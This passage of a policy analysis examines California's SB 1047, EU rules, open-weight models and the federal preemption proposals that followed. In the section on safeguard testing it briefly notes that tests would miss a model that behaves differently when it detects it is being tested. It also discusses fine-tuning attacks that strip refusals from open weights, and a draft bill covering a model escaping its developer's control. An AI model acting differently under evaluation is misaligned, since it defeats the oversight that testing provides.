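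Anthropic had some commercial interest in this outcome, since it wrote the industry's first safety framework and could expect to influence what courts later regarded as best practice. But its explanation fits the rest of its behaviour. It accepted the cost of testing and a share of liability after a catastrophe, but objected to the part of the bill whose cost was hardest to predict.

### Whether the tests existed

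Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee (2024), made a similar argument in a letter to Wiener on August 7. She wrote that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out SB 1047 were significantly underdeveloped. No standardised evaluation could reliably show whether a model was able to cause a critical harm. Lofgren also read the bill as requiring companies to follow guidance from industry and NIST that did not exist. Two days later the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) joined the opposition and gave the same reason.

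*Setting the Record Straight*, the sponsors' reply to a later letter from House Democrats, disputed the claim about NIST, saying that the bill did not make the guidance compulsory and that NIST had published some in July. The first point was correct by then, although early drafts of the bill had required developers to incorporate all covered guidance. The second was only partly correct, because the July document was a draft. The Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed the bill, cited the same draft as proof that the federal government was already acting and a reason to wait for it, whereas Lofgren argued that the guidance did not yet exist.

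Lofgren's main point still holds after these corrections, because guidance on managing the risk of misuse is not a test that a model can pass or fail. But the lack of a test is not clearly a reason to leave developers unregulated, since without one nobody can show that a model is safe either. After the veto, Lofgren repeated in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data. Much of that data would have to come from the kind of testing that SB 1047 required.

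### Why the sponsors wanted flexible wording

Wiener chose the open-ended wording deliberately. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, he argued that nobody could yet specify all the appropriate guidelines, or even the organisations that would write them, because the field was still changing. He also thought a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never act.

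The version that the California Legislature passed let each developer design its own plan, including the tests and safeguards. Because an outsider had to be able to check the plan, each developer would in effect have turned the vague duty into a precise rule for itself, but it would not have known whether the state would accept that rule as reasonable care. Calvin acknowledged this uncertainty and expected people to work out over time how much testing was enough, as they do with the same terms elsewhere in the law.

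Opponents also objected to the bill's few precise provisions, which suggests that a more precise bill would still have met resistance. Andreessen Horowitz called the compute and cost thresholds arbitrary, though they were about as clear as a statute can be. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted the bill to use capability instead, which is much harder to define. Calvin compared the thresholds to a speed limit. A limit of 65 miles an hour doesn't change with traffic and could just as well be 63, but drivers know whether they are obeying it.

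Anthropic also objected to some of the bill's more precise requirements. The July version required developers to describe their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. Anthropic asked legislators to relax this requirement, arguing that safety plans were still "wet clay" and that exact rules could lock the industry into poor practices. It also said a developer could not describe every test in full before a training run that might last several months. It wanted developers to have 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours.

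A company can sincerely make both complaints, because it wants to know what the law requires and to be able to change its methods as it learns. A plan that the company writes and revises itself would give it both, but only if the state gives up the power to reject a poor plan.

### What more detail changed in Europe

The EU tried to solve this problem by putting the detail in a separate document from the law. The AI Act uses broad terms, such as "state-of-the-art" measures, so that it will not become obsolete. European standards bodies would normally have explained these terms, but that can take years. The EU used a Code of Practice instead, which took eleven months, and more than 1,000 participants commented on successive drafts.

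Prović describes the Code as more prescriptive than earlier international frameworks. It specifies which risks a provider must test for, when in a model's life the tests must happen, and how to document them, with templates and deadlines. It is less exact about how to reduce the risks, where the science is least settled. Providers must use state-of-the-art safeguards, but the Code does not specify which ones.

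Companies still objected after the extra detail was added, but many of their objections were now that the rules were too prescriptive. Google signed the Code but warned that the European rules could slow approvals and expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign and complained about legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act.

Most of the large developers did sign, which suggests that they valued the certainty the Commission offered. But the AI Act binds them whether or not they sign, so their signatures show only that they preferred the law with detailed instructions to the law without them. They may still have preferred no law at all. The Commission's power to impose fines is also so recent that companies do not yet know how much protection the Code gives them.

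### What an accepted test would have to show

Better safety research could reduce this uncertainty more directly than it could reduce most other costs of regulation. If developers, regulators and independent scientists all agreed on a test for a dangerous capability, a regulator could not easily demand a different one after a model's release. In the earlier example, the developer would pay $2 million for the accepted test and avoid the other $10 million.

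The results of such a test would have to predict what people could do with the model in practice. A model that answers hard questions about virology might still give a novice little practical help. A biological weapons test would also have to compare people using the model with people using other sources, because SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was reasonably available elsewhere.

The test would also have to cover what the model could do after others had modified it. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples can begin to change a model's behaviour. The committee estimated that this many examples would contain roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. The committee doubted that developers could guarantee their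 models would remain safe after all the fine-tuning for which the bill held them responsible.

Testing safeguards also raises a statistical problem. If a model refuses 3,000 independent dangerous requests in a row, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it would comply with fewer than about 1 in 1,000 requests of the same kind. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million, the tester would need about three million refusals in a row. Even that result would not cover new kinds of requests invented by attackers, or a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

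Different laboratories would need to get the same result from the same test. Researchers can estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but a legislature or regulator would still have to set the pass mark by deciding how much help is unreasonable.

An accepted test would not always make a law less burdensome for developers. If a model failed, the attorney general could much more easily prove that the risk was unreasonable, and the developer would have more trouble defending its release. A company that expected its models to pass would welcome the test, while one that benefited from uncertainty might prefer a vague standard.

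### Evaluation standards in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since run many more evaluations, but the hardest ones still call for judgement. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. It had not established that the model could. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither company's tests gave a clear answer, even though both companies had far more access to their models than any regulator would have.

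Public standards have developed further on procedures than on what counts as passing. NIST issued a second draft of its misuse guidance in January 2025. The European Code leaves much of the choice of risk thresholds to providers. Its exemption for providers who cannot find a qualified external evaluator suggests that the field lacks an established testing profession.

Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer for breaking its published framework, but the law sets no minimum standard for the tests in that framework. This removes most of the uncertainty that Anthropic complained about in 2024, but it also leaves the state with little power over a company that chooses weak tests and follows them.

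## Open-weight models

Developers that publish a model's weights have the hardest time predicting what others might do to it, because they lose control of the model on the day of release. If a researcher discovers a year later that the model gives real help with a step in making a pathogen, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can block the dangerous requests, retrain the model, close suspicious accounts or shut the model down. A developer that published the weights can offer a safer version, but anyone with the old one can keep using it and fine-tune away its refusals without telling the developer. The developer can't get those copies back, however much it spends. An open-weight developer can therefore be unable to meet a duty that a closed developer could meet at little expense.

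### The shutdown requirement

The California Legislature's April 2024 text defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the possession "of a person". Read literally, that included computers outside the developer's control. A developer could avoid the requirement only by ruling out dangerous capabilities, including those the model might have after experts modified it. SIIA and its allies complained in May that the bill would impede open source by requiring developers to build a shutdown capability into their models.

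Wiener replied in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that the duty ended once a developer released the weights, which would make it "more friendly to open source developers than closed source developers". The duty may always have been meant to end there, but the April text did not make this clear.

Legislators rewrote the definition several times. A version from early June exempted copies released under certain standard licences, but the California Chamber of Commerce found the wording "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) then limited the duty to derivatives the developer controlled, and explained that the shutdown capability could be in the hardware running a model instead of in the model itself.

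Andreessen Horowitz pointed out in August that the bill's wording applied this limit to derivatives but not to "a covered model". But the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so downloaded copies were probably already exempt. The final text made the exemption clear by adding "controlled by a developer". The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch as they exploit backdoors in encryption. That would be a good argument against a switch hidden in the weights, but a developer could have met the requirement by turning off its own servers.

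### Responsibility for modified copies

The bill's treatment of derivative models caused more lasting trouble. Under the April version, the original developer had duties concerning any derivative, no matter how much others had retrained it. Later versions moved responsibility to whoever fine-tuned the model extensively enough.

| Provision | April 2024 | June 2024, after committee | As passed |
|---|---|---|---|
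| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in the possession "of a person" | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only a model and derivatives the developer controls |
| Fine-tunes that remain the original developer's responsibility | All | Up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, with a $10 million cost test |
| Release | Developer must refrain if a derivative poses an unreasonable risk | Banned if a derivative poses an unreasonable risk | Banned if a derivative poses an unreasonable risk |

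The early June version had set the limit at 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original model. That is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations for a model trained with 10²⁶, slightly less than the fixed limit that replaced it, and 2.5 × 10²⁶ for a model trained with 10²⁷, more than eight times the fixed limit. The fixed limit therefore relieved developers of very large models sooner.

The limit was still high. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, its flagship open-weight model of July 2024, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Someone would have had to use almost 80 percent as much computing power to fine-tune a covered model before becoming responsible for it. At the rental prices assumed earlier, that would cost about $42 million. Hardly any startup would spend that much on a fine-tune, and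 a criminal who wanted to remove a model's safeguards would not need to. The $10 million cost test, which legislators added in August, would have mattered only once computing prices had fallen by about three quarters.

The California Legislature's final definition of a derivative includes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Taken literally, a copy with every safeguard removed by a $1,000 fine-tune would be neither a covered model nor a derivative. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this. A court might have read the cost as part of the upper limit, or held that the original model had still "materially enabled" the harm.

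The final text limited several duties, including incident reporting and security against unsafe modification, to copies the developer controlled. But the duties to test, to take reasonable care and to withhold an unreasonably risky model still covered what others might turn the model into. The bill therefore affected open-weight developers mainly when they decided whether to publish a model.

### Meta, startups and researchers

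Meta set out its objections in a five-page letter to Wiener in June 2024, signed by its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman. It objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and to safety tests for which no benchmarks existed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations* reported that Meta also called the obligations on developers "disproportionate" because developers could be liable for how someone else used their technology.

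Meta had a commercial interest in releasing open models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs, because suppliers then standardised on them. He expected Meta to benefit from open models in a similar way. Meta could have complied with SB 1047 by keeping its largest models closed, so the bill threatened this strategy more than the company itself. The bill would have affected only Meta's future models, since Llama 3.1 had used less than half the computing power needed to trigger it.

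Many startups build on open models because they cannot afford to train their own, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* described their fear that companies like Meta would stop publishing them. Other startups thought they would be liable themselves. The head of Benchmark Labs, a San Diego weather forecasting company, worried that an arsonist might use one of its forecasts. He acknowledged that the bill did not yet cover the company. It would have done so only if the company's models had passed the compute and cost thresholds.

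Andreessen Horowitz made a similar mistake when it wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, favourable to the bill, pointed out that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations. Wiener told Meta that the bill "doesn't cover startups" and "doesn't ban open sourcing". The claim about startups was nearly always true, but being exempt did not help a startup whose supplier stopped publishing model weights.

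The bill, though meant to make AI safer, could also have deprived independent researchers of some of the models most useful to their work. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier" and argued that open models had been essential to safety research and to interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Outsiders can do little interpretability work on a model they can reach only through a company's website.

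Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) represented parts of all these groups in a joint letter on August 8. EleutherAI is a non-profit that trains and publishes open models. The three organisations supported the bill's goals and its proposed public computing cluster, but wanted the law to divide responsibility according to what each party could do to prevent harm. They wrote that a word processor's developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. The comparison is loose, since a word processor does not teach anyone to make a weapon. They had a stronger argument when they doubted that a developer could specify test results that would give reasonable assurance about every derivative of its model.

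They also thought the bill defined open source too narrowly, because many developers publish weights with legal or technical limits on their use. The final text dropped that definition but kept the responsibility for derivatives.

### What remained true of the final bill

In July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) rejected the claim that the bill was a de facto ban on open-source development. It cited the shutdown amendment and a seat for the open-source community on the board that would oversee the rules. In August, Wiener repeated the point about shutdown to Zoe Lofgren of the House Science Committee, who had cited a report on open weights by the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration. The report had found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

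By the end of August, Wiener was right about the shutdown requirement, but opponents still had a reasonable objection about derivative models. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, signed a joint letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. The letter gave the example of a third party fine-tuning a model on weapons data that the original developer had left out. Its claim that the developer would be liable for "any potential harm" was exaggerated, because the bill required reasonable care and allowed reasonable risks. But the developer would still have had to judge in advance what others might add to the model. If the risk seems too high, a closed developer can still release the model with monitoring and restricted access, while an open developer has to withhold the weights.

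How often that would have happened depends on what counts as an unreasonable risk. Understanding AI compared large models to trucks, which nobody proposes to ban even though people occasionally turn them into bombs. A model that helps attackers break into computers may help defenders even more. Courts often weigh such benefits in negligence cases, but SB 1047 did not specify whether they counted, so a cautious lawyer might have advised Meta not to publish.

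The bill exempted dangerous information that was already public, but not if the only other source was another covered model. A developer therefore could not justify releasing a model by pointing to a rival's equally capable open model.

Some supporters accepted that the bill might stop a release. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." By then the two sides disagreed mainly about how dangerous the next models would be. Wiener thought the next generation probably would not have the relevant capabilities, and open developers might never have to do much beyond testing.

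### The European exemption

The EU AI Act reduces paperwork for providers of open models. A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other providers must give regulators and customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines interpret "open-source" strictly and exclude licences that restrict use by companies above a set number of users. Llama's licence had such a restriction for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

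The EU's exemption for open models does not apply to those that pose systemic risk. This makes sense, because published weights can replace some of the information in a technical file, but they do not make a dangerous model less dangerous. The EU's lower compute threshold also covers open models that SB 1047 would not have covered. The largest version of Llama 3.1 was trained with almost four times the compute of the EU threshold.

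European regulators have had to deal with the same loss of control. Under the Code of Practice, a provider's duty to protect a model's weights against theft ends when it publishes them. The Commission can order a model off the market, but that will not delete the copies people have downloaded. Its guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is 3.3 × 10²⁵, close to California's limit. Mistral signed the Code even though it publishes the weights of many of its models, so publishing weights does not by itself explain why Meta refused.

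### Whether openness explains the opposition

A company's release policy was a better guide to its arguments about SB 1047 than to whether it opposed the bill, which suggests that open release was not the main reason for opposition. Meta published its best models and fought the bill, but OpenAI and Google also opposed it while keeping their strongest models closed. OpenAI (2024) wanted federal rules instead, and Google warned that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Elon Musk backed the bill five months after xAI had published the weights of its Grok-1 model.

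Trade associations made the open-source argument on behalf of much wider memberships. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that the bill's requirements would be "perhaps impossible to comply with" for open models. Transformer's *Wiener* noted that the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM backed, also opposed the bill. Closed developers had no obvious commercial reason to defend open models, since they gain little when a rival gives its model away. But the argument was politically useful because it drew attention to startups and academics rather than the large companies.

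Meta's later conduct shows that a company could stop open releases for reasons other than a law. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. In April 2026, the company launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights, though it hoped to open later versions. OpenAI, by contrast, had released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, in August 2025.

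The Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica had predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if SB 1047 passed. They did, even though Newsom vetoed the bill. This does not show that Meta's 2024 objection was insincere, since the company was then publishing its best models and wanted to remain free to do so. But the veto did not preserve the supply of American open models that startups had feared losing.

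### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

An open-weight developer could comply with a rule like SB 1047's more easily if its safeguards stayed in place after others modified the model. Most safeguards do not, because developers add them at the end of training, when the model already has the dangerous knowledge, and a little more training can make that knowledge accessible again.

One alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, some of them at EleutherAI, removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and showed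 no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing power used for training, which would be under $1 million on a $100 million run.

Filtering the training data is cheap, but it solves only part of the problem. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in a prompt, and an attacker with the right documents or a search tool could put it there. The heaviest fine-tuning attack tested used roughly 10¹⁹ operations, whereas SB 1047 would have held the original developer responsible even after fine-tuning that used more than two million times as many. Filtering is also harder to apply to cyberattacks, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts, still lists easily removed safeguards among the particular risks of open-weight models.

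A developer can also test how dangerous a model could be made before publishing its weights. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reported that even this version fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high capability. SB 1047 would have required roughly this kind of test, so at least one company found it feasible. However, the result shows only that the model was too weak to be very dangerous, not that its safeguards would hold. A stronger model might fail the same test, and if someone later finds a better way to fine-tune gpt-oss, OpenAI cannot recall the published weights.

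## Competition with China, other states and the case for federal law

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener dated August 21, 2024. It argued that frontier AI was a matter of national security, that the bill threatened America's lead over countries like China and would drive talent out of California, and that federal rules would be better than "a patchwork of state laws". OpenAI had little reason to oppose the bill over copies of its models that it couldn't recall, because it kept its strongest models closed.

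Opponents often made these arguments together, but the arguments lead to different conclusions. If strict rules help China catch up, a federal law as strict as SB 1047 would do as much damage as the state bill. If the danger is that companies will leave California, a national law would remove it, however strict. A company that objects only to states regulating frontier AI should accept the same duties from Congress.

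### What OpenAI objected to

Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, because although OpenAI named the safety and security protocols, enforcement by the attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models, its complaint was that state bodies would be in charge. It did not call the protocols too strict or the penalties too high, or mention audits, the shutdown requirement or damages. It also supported "the intent behind some of its provisions".

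Wiener exaggerated when he added that OpenAI had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". Neither word appears in the letter. OpenAI may have disliked provisions that its letter didn't mention, since a company lobbying a legislature chooses the arguments it thinks most persuasive. The letter is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wanted to argue in public, but weaker evidence that it could have accepted the bill's requirements.

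### Delay and the race with China

The China argument is strongest if the race is close. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a rule delays each of their releases by a month. Their lead in released models falls by a sixth, while a Chinese developer beyond the reach of California's courts loses nothing. DeepSeek's low reported cost for V3 suggests that such a developer might not meet the bill's cost threshold anyway. Losing the lead could also defeat the purpose of the law, because the most dangerous models would then come from developers that California could not regulate.

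A country can also lose influence if other countries build on its rival's models. OpenAI's letter cited an article in which Altman suggested sharing American AI with allies and the developing world. If an American company had to withhold a model, programmers elsewhere might adopt a Chinese one, design their products around it, and not switch when the American model came out. This applies most to open models, which people can adapt and run without the developer's permission.

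The direct costs estimated earlier are too small to support either version of the argument. Suppose the computing power used for frontier models grows fourfold a year. A developer that diverts $1.5 million from a $100 million training budget to compliance loses 1.5 percent of its computing power, or about four days of growth. If compliance cost $15 million, the developer would fall about six weeks behind. With a $1 billion training budget, the same $15 million would set it back only about four days.

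A one-month wait before release sets a developer back a month, whatever its budget. But these delays do not necessarily add up. If the developer can train its next model while the last one awaits release, a one-month delay to every model leaves it one month behind in total. The gap grows only if the developer needs revenue or experience from one release to build the next.

The final version of SB 1047 had no waiting period, so the argument about competition with China depends mainly on the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. That ban could have kept an American model off the market while a similar Chinese one spread. Whether this would have been a mistake depends on how much harm a second dangerous model would add, and the bill gave courts little guidance on this.

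Some of the companies have since accepted that development might have to slow down. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown "when needed", according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. In September, leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development. These positions are compatible with a fear of China, because a coordinated slowdown would also restrain rivals, but they are harder to reconcile with the idea that the United States cannot accept any delay.

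John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, said that month that Congress could guard against the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead", according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Senators were still negotiating the bill he was describing, so his comment was a political judgement rather than an estimate of its effects.

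### Whether companies would leave California

In its letter, OpenAI predicted that SB 1047 would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It also quoted Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. The Encina study had made a similar prediction.

A developer could not have escaped SB 1047 by moving its headquarters out of California because, as Wiener pointed out, the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. Changing the state of incorporation would not have helped either, since many of California's largest technology companies were already Delaware corporations. To avoid the bill, a developer would have had to give up its Californian customers. One that earned $5 billion a year in the state would have lost more than 300 times the higher compliance estimate of $15 million.

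Withholding a product is a more realistic threat than moving, because a company can do it quickly and reverse it later. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. A developer might do the same in California if it feared a large court judgment, but it would lose customers in its home state.

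SB 53 has applied since January 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which a developer planning to leave the state would have had little reason to do. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed Illinois's stricter SB 315, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Moving to New York or Illinois would bring little relief, because similar laws are due to take effect in both states in January 2027.

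This tests the 2024 prediction only partially, because SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047 and less than a year is too short to show where founders will start their next companies. Housing, taxes and electricity supplies also influence where companies go, so a company's departure would not by itself show that a safety law caused it.

### Why the federal government might do it better

OpenAI's case for federal regulation was stronger than its prediction of an exodus. Testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon may require classified information, which federal agencies have and California's attorney general does not. OpenAI also argued that states competing with the federal government for the few people qualified to do this work would spread them too thinly. In 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that meaningful legislation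 would require experts at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models.

A state law can use federal expertise, however, as SB 1047 and SB 53 both did by referring to federal guidance or standards. Wiener agreed that ideally Congress would regulate frontier AI, but he doubted that it would. He noted that California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had waited for Congress.

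The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047 would duplicate federal efforts, but many of those efforts were voluntary or easy to undo. OpenAI's letter opposing the bill relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, five months after the letter. A federal statute would have been more durable, but Congress had not passed one.

OpenAI compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which it said the federal government primarily regulates. The comparison only partly supports its case, because state commissions long regulated local telephone service, and California's privacy law applies to internet companies.

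The patchwork argument would be strong if one state required something that another prohibited. So far, the three frontier laws are similar enough that a company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest version. The larger risk for companies is that dozens of states might pass laws that differ more.

### What companies asked Congress for

OpenAI's letter supported three federal bills. One would give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, the backing of Congress. The others would expand researchers' access to computing and train more AI workers. In August 2024, OpenAI wanted frontier developers to answer to the federal government, but it did not endorse a federal bill that would have made them take precautions comparable to those in SB 1047.

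In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to relieve AI companies of state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, which would preempt state law without imposing binding safety duties. That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Andreessen Horowitz backed the moratorium, but Anthropic opposed it, and Amodei argued for a federal transparency standard instead.

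The Byrd rule limits what the Senate can include in a budget bill that needs only a simple majority, so senators made the moratorium a condition of broadband funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explained. Gabriel Weil called the new funding "a fig leaf". In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous, and called for legislation to preempt them. The order imposed no safety duties on developers. Trump was seeking the preemption that OpenAI had requested in March. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

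The proposals of 2026 combined preemption with federal duties:

| Proposal | Duties on developers | Effect on state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Ten-year ban on most state AI regulation in the House version | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | Lawsuits and funding conditions | Signed, but cannot displace state law by itself |
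| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection, independent verification | Three-year preemption | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Transparency and independent assessments | Preempts the three state frontier laws | Pending in House committee in September 2026 |
| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | Duty of care; government testing; possible ban on release | Blocks state enforcement on certain AI risks | Stalled by September 29 |
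| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Outside evaluation and security protocols; court orders against dangerous models | Preempts state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Anthropic promised to revise it |

Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, wrote the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and Trahan cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason to join him. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's duties as close to those in the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little.

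According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework that same week. Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). It was willing to accept preemption of state laws, but only in exchange for federal duties.

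Obernolte and Trahan turned their draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with four other members from both parties. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill covers companies based on how much they invest in AI research and development. That could prevent developers from avoiding its duties by training models with less compute, as they can under compute-based laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

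### A federal duty of care

The Senate negotiations produced a proposal much closer to SB 1047. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the products. The government could also block an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court.

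The Senate proposal would have answered OpenAI's complaint about who should regulate, but it kept some features that companies had disliked in California. Officials could act before any harm occurred, and nobody had settled what "reasonable" would mean. Company responses to a finished text would have been a good test of the companies' argument for federal law, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators had not published one by mid-September. Trump suggested that existing powers were enough, so it was doubtful that he would sign a bill. At the end of September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce one before the November election.

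Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on October 16, would have given officials less power. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. That harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Evaluators would register with Commerce, and the developers they checked could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

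In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves without meeting federal standards, so companies might hire whichever one was cheapest and least demanding. A court would have to consider how blocking a model would hurt its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim credited the draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

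Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the general approach but promised changes. He wrote that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and that the revised draft would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not restrain regulation. He wanted courts to act quickly on blocking models in an emergency but also to guard against abuse of that power. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that ordinary safety law was a poor guide to irreversible mistakes, and that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards.

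The draft would limit the federal government much as Anthropic had wanted to limit California in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047. Anthropic seems to object to broad official discretion at either level, so giving SB 1047's original powers to the federal government instead would not have satisfied it. In December Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

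Preemption can be worth far more to a company than the cost of the duties that come with it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that some state will pass a rule that costs the company $500 million. The chance of at least one such rule over three years is 27 percent, so three years of preemption would be worth about $136 million, and ten years about $326 million. These figures are too high if states pass the same rules once preemption ends, but even a fraction of that value would exceed the cost of publishing reports and hiring auditors.

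For the same reason, a company might now accept federal duties that it would have resisted in 2024. With each new state law, the company has more to gain from preemption, and supporters of the state laws have more to demand in return. After Illinois added audits to the requirements it shared with California and New York, supporters who accepted a preemptive federal bill without audits would have given up a protection that a state had already secured.

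## Opponents the bills did not regulate

Venture capital firms, startup incubators and most trade associations do not train frontier models, so SB 1047 and the RAISE Act would not have required them to conduct tests, undergo audits or file reports. Some of them still campaigned harder than the developers did. They may have wanted to protect their investments, keep open models available or prevent stricter laws, or they may have objected in principle to regulating models.

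### Andreessen Horowitz's letter

On July 1, 2024, Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, accusing both of misrepresenting SB 1047. A month later, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) raised seven objections in a 14-page reply from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy.

| Objection | Argument | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | Their training costs "routinely exceed" $100 million, and the thresholds will catch more of them each year | Confuses money raised with the cost of training one model |
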